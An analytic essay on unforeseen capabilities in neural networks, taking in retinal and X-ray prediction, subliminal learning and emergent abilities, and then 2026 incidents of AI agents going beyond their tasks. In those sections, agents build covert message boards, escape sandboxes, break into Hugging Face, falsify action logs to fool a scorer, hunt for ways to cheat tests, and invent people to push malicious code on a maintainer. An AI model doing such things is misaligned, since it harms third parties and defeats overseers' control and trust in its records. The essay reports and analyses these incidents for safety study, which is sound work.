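Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, looked for signs of heart disease risk in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The team, mostly from Google, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, each labelled with whatever the team knew of the patient's age, sex, blood pressure and smoking. The networks learned to predict these from the image alone.

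The team tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from a British research study and 999 from an American eye-screening service. The networks predicted sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97 in both groups. The AUC is the probability that a network will rate a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the British group, the networks' estimates of age were wrong by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time. They predicted smoking less well, with an AUC of 0.71.

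Ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from retinal photographs any better than chance, according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Poplin's team trained its networks on photographs labelled with each patient's sex, so the networks did not start to detect sex unprompted. The surprise was that the photographs contained enough information for the networks to learn to do it.

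A designer with less data could easily have underestimated this ability. In results that Delavari and colleagues list from several teams, a network trained on about 174,000 images reached an AUC of 0.93, but networks trained on fewer than 4,000 reached only 0.60 to 0.75.

Poplin's team trained smaller networks to map the areas of an image that most influence a prediction. Ophthalmologists examined the maps for 100 images without knowing what each network was predicting. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Such a map doesn't show which feature of the disc matters, so a network could be using its colour, shape or size.

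Later researchers directly measured possible differences between men's and women's eyes. One team combined known features, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the blood vessels, and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults, according to its later paper *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. The women's discs were more oval, and their retinas reflected more green and blue light. In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) point out that the team tested about 40 features without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 40 features unrelated to sex would look significant by chance.

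Delavari's team took its hypotheses from a trained network instead. It used maps like Poplin's to list possible differences, tested them on 100 new images, and retested those that held up on another 400. The area around the disc was darker in men, and men's blood vessels had more branches and junctions. All the differences were small, and the largest, in the number of junctions, was about 0.3 standard deviations. If the number of junctions follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, it would give an AUC of only about 0.58 by itself. Reaching 0.97 would take roughly 80 independent features of that strength.

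The large networks therefore probably combine many weak clues or use stronger ones that nobody has identified. Some clues may also be specific to one set of photographs. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) linked predictions of male sex to more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The experts consulted suspected that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in that dataset might explain the result.

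### Race in X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that a scan does not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several large sets of scans to predict patients' self-reported race. For Black patients, the AUC on chest X-rays was 0.94 to 0.99, and it was still at least 0.96 when they tested a network on X-rays from a different hospital system. The best AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

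The team then tried to explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include most of the bone, had little effect. Disease may still play some part, because the score fell to 0.75 for a network trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of disease.

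The team also failed to trace the signal to one part of the image. When it divided X-rays into a 3 by 3 grid, one square was in most cases nearly as good as the whole image. It then filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, until the radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays. Networks trained on these images still performed well. Even images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels gave results slightly better than chance.

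As with the retinas, the researchers had supplied the labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes an experiment that comes closer to showing an unforeseen sense. The researchers trained one network to detect disease in chest X-rays and another to recognise images of the same patient. They then replaced each network's last layer, which turns the features the network has extracted into an answer, and trained the new layer to predict race while keeping all the other weights fixed. The AUC was 0.86 for the first network and 0.83 for the second. Both networks had therefore preserved information about race, although nobody had trained them to.

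### What researchers have explained since

Part of the signal lies simply in how much of each shade of grey an X-ray contains. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted the pixels of each shade and discarded their positions. A program given only these counts predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.77, against 0.99 for networks given the whole image. The 0.77 comes from X-rays pooled across several hospitals with different mixes of patients, so the program may have partly learned to tell the hospitals apart. But the AUC was still 0.75 on X-rays from a single hospital system, taken with one model of machine at one voltage setting.

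The way a hospital takes an X-ray also affects how well a network can predict race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work by Lotter that found the patient's position to be a major contributor. Sutariya and Petersen used only front and back views, kept one image per patient, and varied the training images by rotating and flipping them. They then trained a network to diagnose disease and tested how well a new last layer could predict race. The AUC was only 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs reduced the second figure to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. These results are not directly comparable with Banerjee's, because the two teams used different racial groups and test sets, but they suggest that careful preparation of the images can remove much of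 the information about race.

Training on X-rays may not teach a network to detect race. Sutariya and Petersen report a finding by Glocker and colleagues that networks trained to diagnose a single disease encode race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Instead, a general-purpose description of an image may retain enough detail for someone to recover race from it later.

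A network can also encode race without using it to make a diagnosis. Earlier research found that diagnostic networks missed disease more often in Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues thought that networks appeared to use their ability to detect race in producing such differences. But according to Sutariya and Petersen, the differences tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the distribution of disease. Some of the safety concern remains however this dispute is settled, because a radiologist who can't see the signal can't tell from the image that a network is using it. The American regulator had approved 671 AI devices for radiology by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

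### A preference for wolves, passed on in numbers

Language models provide a stranger example of an unforeseen input. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the method and repeat it on smaller models:

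1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

In one experiment, the student model was trained on numbers that contained no visible reference to wolves. It mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training and in 50.4% afterwards. In another version of the experiment, the figure reached 97.9%.

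The effect depended heavily on how the researchers trained the student. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. If W₀ is a table of original weights with d rows and d′ columns, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d′ columns, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, but a correction of rank 8 has only 64,000 adjustable numbers.

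The student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank with the strongest effect varied by animal, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly. They suggest that at certain ranks, the easiest way for the student to imitate the teacher's choice of digits also gives it the teacher's preference. With more freedom, the student can presumably match the digits in some other way.

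The text before the question mattered just as much. Operators usually place a short standing instruction, called a system prompt, before a conversation. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when its system prompt named ChatGPT during both training and testing. When the researchers tested the same student with a prompt that named Qwen, the model's real name, it mentioned wolves in 0.9% of its answers. Replacing the prompt with gibberish during both training and testing almost eliminated the effect.

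Nief's team also switched the correction on and off at individual words, much as Thompson clamped individual cells. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little. Other researchers found that the effect vanished if training ignored the digits where the teacher's and student's predictions would have differed. These results show roughly where the signal is and what activates it, but they don't fully explain why a liking for wolves affects a choice of digits.

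Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon a fragile side effect of LoRA. Their evidence supports this for the small public models they tested, but Cloud's team had reliably found the phenomenon in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which it trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies. Nief's team did not find the phenomenon in Llama 3.1, another public model, so it is not a general property of language models.

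Subliminal learning resembles what happened with Ofria's digital organisms, which recognised a test by using numbers meant for a calculation. The student model likewise learned through numbers that the researchers had chosen as its input, not through a new channel. The researchers checked these numbers, but only for what a person could read in them.

### Why nobody specifies a language model's skills

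To train a language model, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The measure of error, called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i, and N is the number of tokens. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss would be 1.39, and the model would be as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

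A language model improves at translation, arithmetic and programming because its training text contains translations, sums and programs, and these skills help it predict that text. The formula used in this first stage of training does not specify these skills. It rewards any ability that helps with prediction, and nobody lists those abilities. Developers usually train the model further on tasks they have chosen, so some of its final skills are deliberate.

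The loss is fairly easy to forecast. In controlled experiments, it falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power. Developers can use these curves, known as scaling laws, to estimate a large model's loss from smaller models, but the curves do not directly show which tasks the large model can perform.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of measure

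In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their test for tasks in which the prompt includes a few solved examples. An ability is emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Their examples included multi-step reasoning. If abilities do appear this way, a developer who tested only small models would get no warning of them.

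Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability that each token is right | Probability that the whole answer is right |
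|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The first column rises by 0.05 each time, but the second rises by 9 points, then 15, then 25. A researcher who recorded only whether complete answers were correct would see the improvement speed up, although nothing about the model had changed abruptly. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 50 tokens, the chance of a correct answer rises from about one in 70,000 when p is 0.80 to about one in 13 when p is 0.95.

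A small test can also make a weak ability look absent. If p, the chance of getting each token right, is 0.5, the model will get about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

The same calculation shows how a scaling law can produce an apparent jump. The average loss per token is L = −ln p, so the chance of getting all ten tokens right is e^(−10L). If, for illustration, L halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the chance of success rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Anyone who knew the law for L could have forecast all five percentages from the start.

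### Jumps that remain under a smoother measure

The ten-token calculation does not apply to a multiple-choice test on which the whole answer is a single letter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, examined models at intermediate stages of training on two such tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, Du's team recorded the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It also used the Brier score,

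(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²,

where ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is not. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0. The score therefore registers even a slight preference for the right answer.

All three measures improved markedly only after the loss fell below a certain threshold, which shows that changing the measure does not remove every jump. Du and colleagues therefore proposed to define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under this definition, a developer could still predict a jump by forecasting the loss, but would need to know the threshold. The experiment located each threshold by examining models that had already passed it.

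Other researchers dispute whether these abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attributed the abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt). If they are right, a larger model performs a new task by combining things it could already do. That would make the ability less mysterious, but not necessarily easier to predict. Layzell's board also produced an unforeseen result from familiar parts, in that case copper tracks and switches.

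*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The answer depends on the purpose of the measurement. The finer measure is better for studying how a model learns, but the all-or-nothing measure is often the relevant one for judging what the model can do, because a program with one wrong token may not run.

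### Can smaller models predict what larger ones will do?

Schaeffer's argument gave researchers reason to expect that they could forecast abilities by measuring them well, but the results so far are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) accepts that a different measure sometimes removes a jump, but cites other improvements that remain "stubbornly emergent". Performance on some tasks also gets worse before it gets better. If the curve changes direction at a certain scale, researchers can't use models below that scale to predict what happens above it.

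*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists several ways researchers have tried to predict how well a model will perform a task. These include more flexible curves and two-step predictions, first from computing power to loss and then from loss to task performance. The paper concludes that reliable prediction "remains a challenge" and proposes training a neural network to make the forecasts instead.

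*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared models trained on the same text. Models with the same loss had similar abilities, even if they differed in size, amount of training or randomly chosen internal design. But the relationship between loss and ability varied widely from task to task. It was not always predictable, and on some tasks a lower loss did not mean better performance.

Outside controlled experiments, developers change the training text and much else from one model to the next. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple laws under controlled conditions, but those laws frequently fail under realistic ones. One reason is that training after the first stage can bring out abilities a model already had. Models built with similar amounts of computing power can therefore perform very differently. A developer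 who correctly forecast an ability from computing power might still be wrong about the finished product.

The same paper cites a finding that models appear more predictable on a test when they have trained on its tasks. A neat performance curve may therefore partly reflect that training, which would make it weaker evidence that performance on unfamiliar tasks can be predicted. Forecasts recorded before a larger model exists are a stricter check than curves fitted to finished models, because the forecaster cannot adjust the curve to fit the result.

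Schaeffer's argument shows that a sharp jump in a score does not prove a sharp change in the model. It does not let a developer predict when a model will become good enough at a task to matter, which requires a law that holds beyond the models already tested. It also does not identify which abilities to measure, because a researcher needs a task and its correct answers before calculating the probability of each correct token. The argument therefore cannot be applied to an ability that nobody has thought to test, and it does not weaken the third premise, about incomplete lists.

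### What networks share with evolved circuits

Neural networks and evolved circuits both come from searches that score results and leave the method open. A diagnostic network can retain information about race, and a student model can acquire a preference while learning a set of digits, because nothing in the score discourages either. The result may also depend on conditions nobody intended to matter. Changing the name in a system prompt nearly eliminated the preference for wolves, just as unplugging a soldering iron stopped some of Layzell's oscillators.

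Thompson could not put a probe inside his chip, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and repeat a calculation exactly, as often as necessary. They can also copy the weights to another computer and expect nearly the same behaviour, whereas the oscillator that Whitley's team evolved failed on three other chips. Even with this access, and years to study the networks that read retinas and X-rays, researchers can still account for only part of the signal.

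None of these networks has a novel sensor by Bird and Layzell's definition. The pixels of an X-ray are a fixed set of inputs, like the 16 sensors of the Khepera robot, and the network can detect only what affects them. It used differences between pixels that people had overlooked. Layzell's circuits, by contrast, responded to something that was not one of their specified inputs.

Language models also differ from evolved circuits in where their abilities come from. A model learns from translations and programs that people wrote, and its developers generally hope it will gain a wide range of skills. They may not foresee the details or timing of an ability, but they usually foresee its general kind, which was not true of the radio. When a network only labels scans or completes text, people also choose each input and decide what to do with each output, so these cases support the first four premises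 much better than the fifth.

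## Have AI agents reached resources they were not given?

Unlike a network that labels X-rays, an AI agent can act, because its developers connect a language model to tools that run commands, install software or browse the web. In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic used such tools to reach accounts, servers and people outside their tasks. In the best-documented case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

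### A package server used as a message board

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, and usually means to keep them separate. Many tasks need extra software, so OpenAI let the agents download it from an internal server called Artifactory. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an agent that could not get a protein database file it needed during training on 12 May. The agent reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own.

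The agents did not have to break into anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login to a server for fetching packages. OpenAI had not noticed that the same login also let them communicate by leaving files where others could read them.

Later in May, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the server to communicate, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and it failed. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new message board, this time in folder names.

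### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that serves as proof of success. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what happened between 7 and 13 July. Two came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

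OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most about 6% of the total. But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. These figures don't show that the board changed the agents' behaviour, because most of the agents that went looking for it were already trying to cheat.

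On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents then used the credentials and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored data in a user's account at another, unnamed organisation, and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service.

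Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents got into OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI responded on 20 July by removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created. That day it also realised that its agents were probably behind the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The agents had therefore controlled some of OpenAI's machines for a while without its knowledge, but OpenAI was able to shut the agents down once it investigated.

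### What the agents were after

Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, because the weakness an agent is supposed to exploit can't actually be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

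(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the flag for any task without doing the task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which says that an agent must use the intended weakness as well as produce the correct flag. The agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. From then on, much of the activity on the board was a search for ways to make a false success look genuine.

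Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on answers, calling the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Each account may fit a different stage. The agent that broke into the Modal application on 9 July did so in case an earlier test there had already solved its task. But OpenAI reports that most agents already had the correct flag by the time of the main attack, so Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits that stage better.

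OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the second check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out in the first few hours, and nothing they did afterwards improved their scores.

OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This resembles the "convergent instrumental goals" that Semafor suggested as an explanation for cryptocurrency mining in the ROME case. The evidence is much better in OpenAI's case, because investigators could read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. That reasoning points to a narrow purpose. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do.

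The independent investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves.

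The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents managed to falsify the records of their actions. Some agents developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. The cases they noticed were small trials, and the agents' written reasons for tampering always concerned the automated scorer, not people. Still, which account is right matters to anyone who has to reconstruct an incident from such records.

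### What OpenAI did not foresee

OpenAI expected its models to have some skill at hacking, since it ran the tests to measure that skill. It did not expect so many agents to work together. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the agents' joint results, even if it had run for a very long time.

The agents got out of the sandbox by using flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. Still, the server was an obvious place to look for flaws, because it was one of the few things the agents could reach and it had its own internet connection.

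The message board was a surprise in May. By July, it could surprise only people who had not heard about it or had not understood its importance. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the server failure did not realise what the messages meant, although another team had seen some of them in late May. The engineer's warning before the Three Mile Island accident was lost in much the same way.

The agents' willingness to attack another company is harder to classify. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but took part anyway. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as authorisation. Others refused, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Since agents in the same situation behaved so differently, a developer who had watched only a few of them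 could have concluded that the model was safe.

Training probably explains part of this behaviour. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly. The program that scored the task rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this sort of probing and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind the intrusion. It suspects that the messages began because it had trained some models to cooperate on shared tasks, and they continued to do so on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

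This fits the second premise of the argument for loss of control, that a search which scores only results will use whatever helps. Training was one such search, and it made agents more inclined to look for unintended tools. The agents then carried out a second search, for those tools, during the tests.

### Messages on a German wiki

In September, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) described an earlier case on the public internet. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

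Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents wrote 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names they chose for themselves. That is about five messages per name, compared with nearly 60 per agent on the board that Wijk and colleagues studied. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent may have used several names.

The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI through indirect evidence. About half of the names suggested a connection with the company, and public server logs showed that much of the activity came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI at first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it later acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and said its practices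 for disclosing misaligned behaviour needed to expand.

Whether the agents hacked the site is disputed. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt and that OpenAI disagreed. Wikis are meant for people to write on, so an agent that only posts a message is using the site normally. But when a moderator began deleting the pages in June, agents clearly went against the moderator's wishes by making backup copies and telling one another where to find them.

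Other volunteers soon found more sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents had also reused other people's exposed access keys to collect public crime data from the FBI. These agents had permission to use the web, so they did not need to escape to read it. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI had meant to prevent them from posting. Their designers did not foresee that the agents would use their access to information to communicate.

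### Ten runs out of 122

These cases were found because something went wrong or because somebody looked for them, so they do not show how often agents go beyond their tasks. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a rough rate, based on 122 runs of a hacking challenge using seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

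| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Models went out of bounds in 8% of runs overall, but the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs, but there would be a 5% chance of that result even if their true rate were 6.6%.

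In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

The agents used internet access that AISI had deliberately given them for downloading tools; they did not escape from a sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not previously seen a need to. It had considered what the agents might download, but had not anticipated that they would use the connection to deceive strangers.

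The calculation for the other five models assumes independent runs, but AISI's runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long sequence by a single agent. So the 8% figure describes this set of tests and would be a poor forecast for another.

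In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that more capable agents will increasingly find their own ways to communicate. The wiki and the package server are limited evidence of a general trend, because both cases involve OpenAI's agents over the same few months. The messages between AISI's agents add a case involving another company's model, tested by a different organisation.

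### Were these errors in the set-up?

OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. There is good evidence that the set-up mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it during ExploitGym. Such attacks could become more than 100 times rarer when the model had the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which was not running during the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

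AISI likewise found mistakes in its own test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope. People who read these incidents as errors can reasonably conclude that the results are weak evidence about ordinary use, where tasks are usually possible and safeguards are on.

The reply is that an unforeseen affordance is an opening the designers overlooked. Layzell would not have evolved a radio if he had shielded his circuit board from radio waves or measured each circuit for longer. His set-up was faulty in that sense, but he learned which precaution he needed only after the radio had evolved. Similarly, OpenAI could have given each agent a separate login for the package server, and it stopped sharing the login in new work after agents had shown what they could do with it.

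The reply is right about the third premise, which concerns what designers can list in advance. It does not show that such openings are common, or that they stay dangerous once someone finds them. Events in July were a small test of the second point. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about by 6 July, but agents reached the internet again through a different flaw on 8 July. This tested repairs to one server, not a complete redesign. The agents also had an advantage because OpenAI had trained them during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were open, and erasing the messages did not erase what that training had reinforced.

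Errors in the set-up also explain how the agent could act this way better than why it did. An open connection allows an agent to contact a stranger, but gives it no reason to invent false identities. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, because AISI reports that the agent did the same in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

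The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but its value depends on how many agents a company runs. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack the systems around them. Safeguards that made such attacks 100 times rarer would still leave ten. Even ten could matter, because in both May and July a single agent's note was enough to start a message board.

### How far the agents resemble the evolved radio

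Designers installed the package server for one purpose, but OpenAI's agents also used it for another, as Layzell's circuits did with the copper tracks. A closer parallel is the cells in Thompson's chip that affected others without a signal wire, perhaps through their shared power supply. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they all used one server that nobody had counted as a connection between them.

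Unlike Layzell's genetic algorithm, the agents also recognised what they had found. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that wrote, on finding the board, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Roli and colleagues, who deny that algorithms can discover new uses, could answer that the model's training data included material about message boards and hackers, and that the model was recombining familiar ideas. That may be true, in which case people who know the same material have a better chance of predicting such an agent's methods than anyone had of predicting the radio.

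Planning makes a larger difference. Layzell's search could not progress without some immediate reward, but the agents worked for days without any. Some even volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. In a genetic algorithm, a candidate that spoiled its own score would leave no offspring, and the search would lose whatever it had discovered. Agents that write down their results can therefore find uses of their surroundings that take several unrewarded steps to reach.

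An evolved circuit responds only to the score it actually receives, whereas the agents acted on a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. A designer who studies a fitness function closely may be able to guess which faults a search will exploit, as Thompson did when he chose his constants so that a plain wire would score zero. Studying OpenAI's scorer would not have revealed why its agents tried to get into Hugging Face, because the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to defeat.

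## Does an unforeseen capability lead to loss of control?

In July, OpenAI's agents gained control of a research cluster through openings that nobody had listed, but the company shut them down. An unforeseen capability can therefore do harm without defeating human control. The argument's fifth premise, that some unlisted uses would defeat human control, needs separate evidence. Writers on AI risk have often illustrated this premise with the evolved circuits from Sussex.

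### How the circuits entered the debate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described both Sussex experiments in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He used them to show that a search can meet a formal criterion in a way its user did not expect or intend. His account of the radio agrees with Bird and Layzell's on the main points, but he also wrote that other evolved circuits "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring the board or whether a soldering iron was connected to the laboratory's power supply.

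That word is misleading. Some circuits needed the oscilloscope's connection to 0 volts, and others apparently lost a starting condition when someone unplugged the iron, but neither kind used information about the equipment for anything. The difference between depending on equipment and detecting it matters for safety, because a machine that could detect a measuring instrument might behave well only while people were watching. Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped copying themselves when they received his test numbers, are a much better precedent for that worry.

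Steven Johnson's essay on the radio, *Superintelligence Now!* (How We Get To Next), is less accurate. The radio circuits' signal was weak and unsteady, but Johnson writes that the circuit settled on "a reliable sine wave", more or less indistinguishable from the output of an oscillator designed by engineers. He also leaves out the ten runs that produced real oscillators.

Johnson's larger mistake is to say that the search escaped "the boundaries of the simulation". Layzell tested every circuit on a physical board, so there was no simulation to escape from. Johnson also predicts that people will fail to contain machines cleverer than themselves because they will not realise what the machines have taken over, such as a stock exchange or the internet. But Layzell did find out what his circuits were doing. Although the radio is good evidence that a search can surprise its makers, it is no evidence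 that they cannot discover the surprise and stop it. Johnson acknowledges that the fears about AI may be false alarms.

### Yudkowsky's slow aliens

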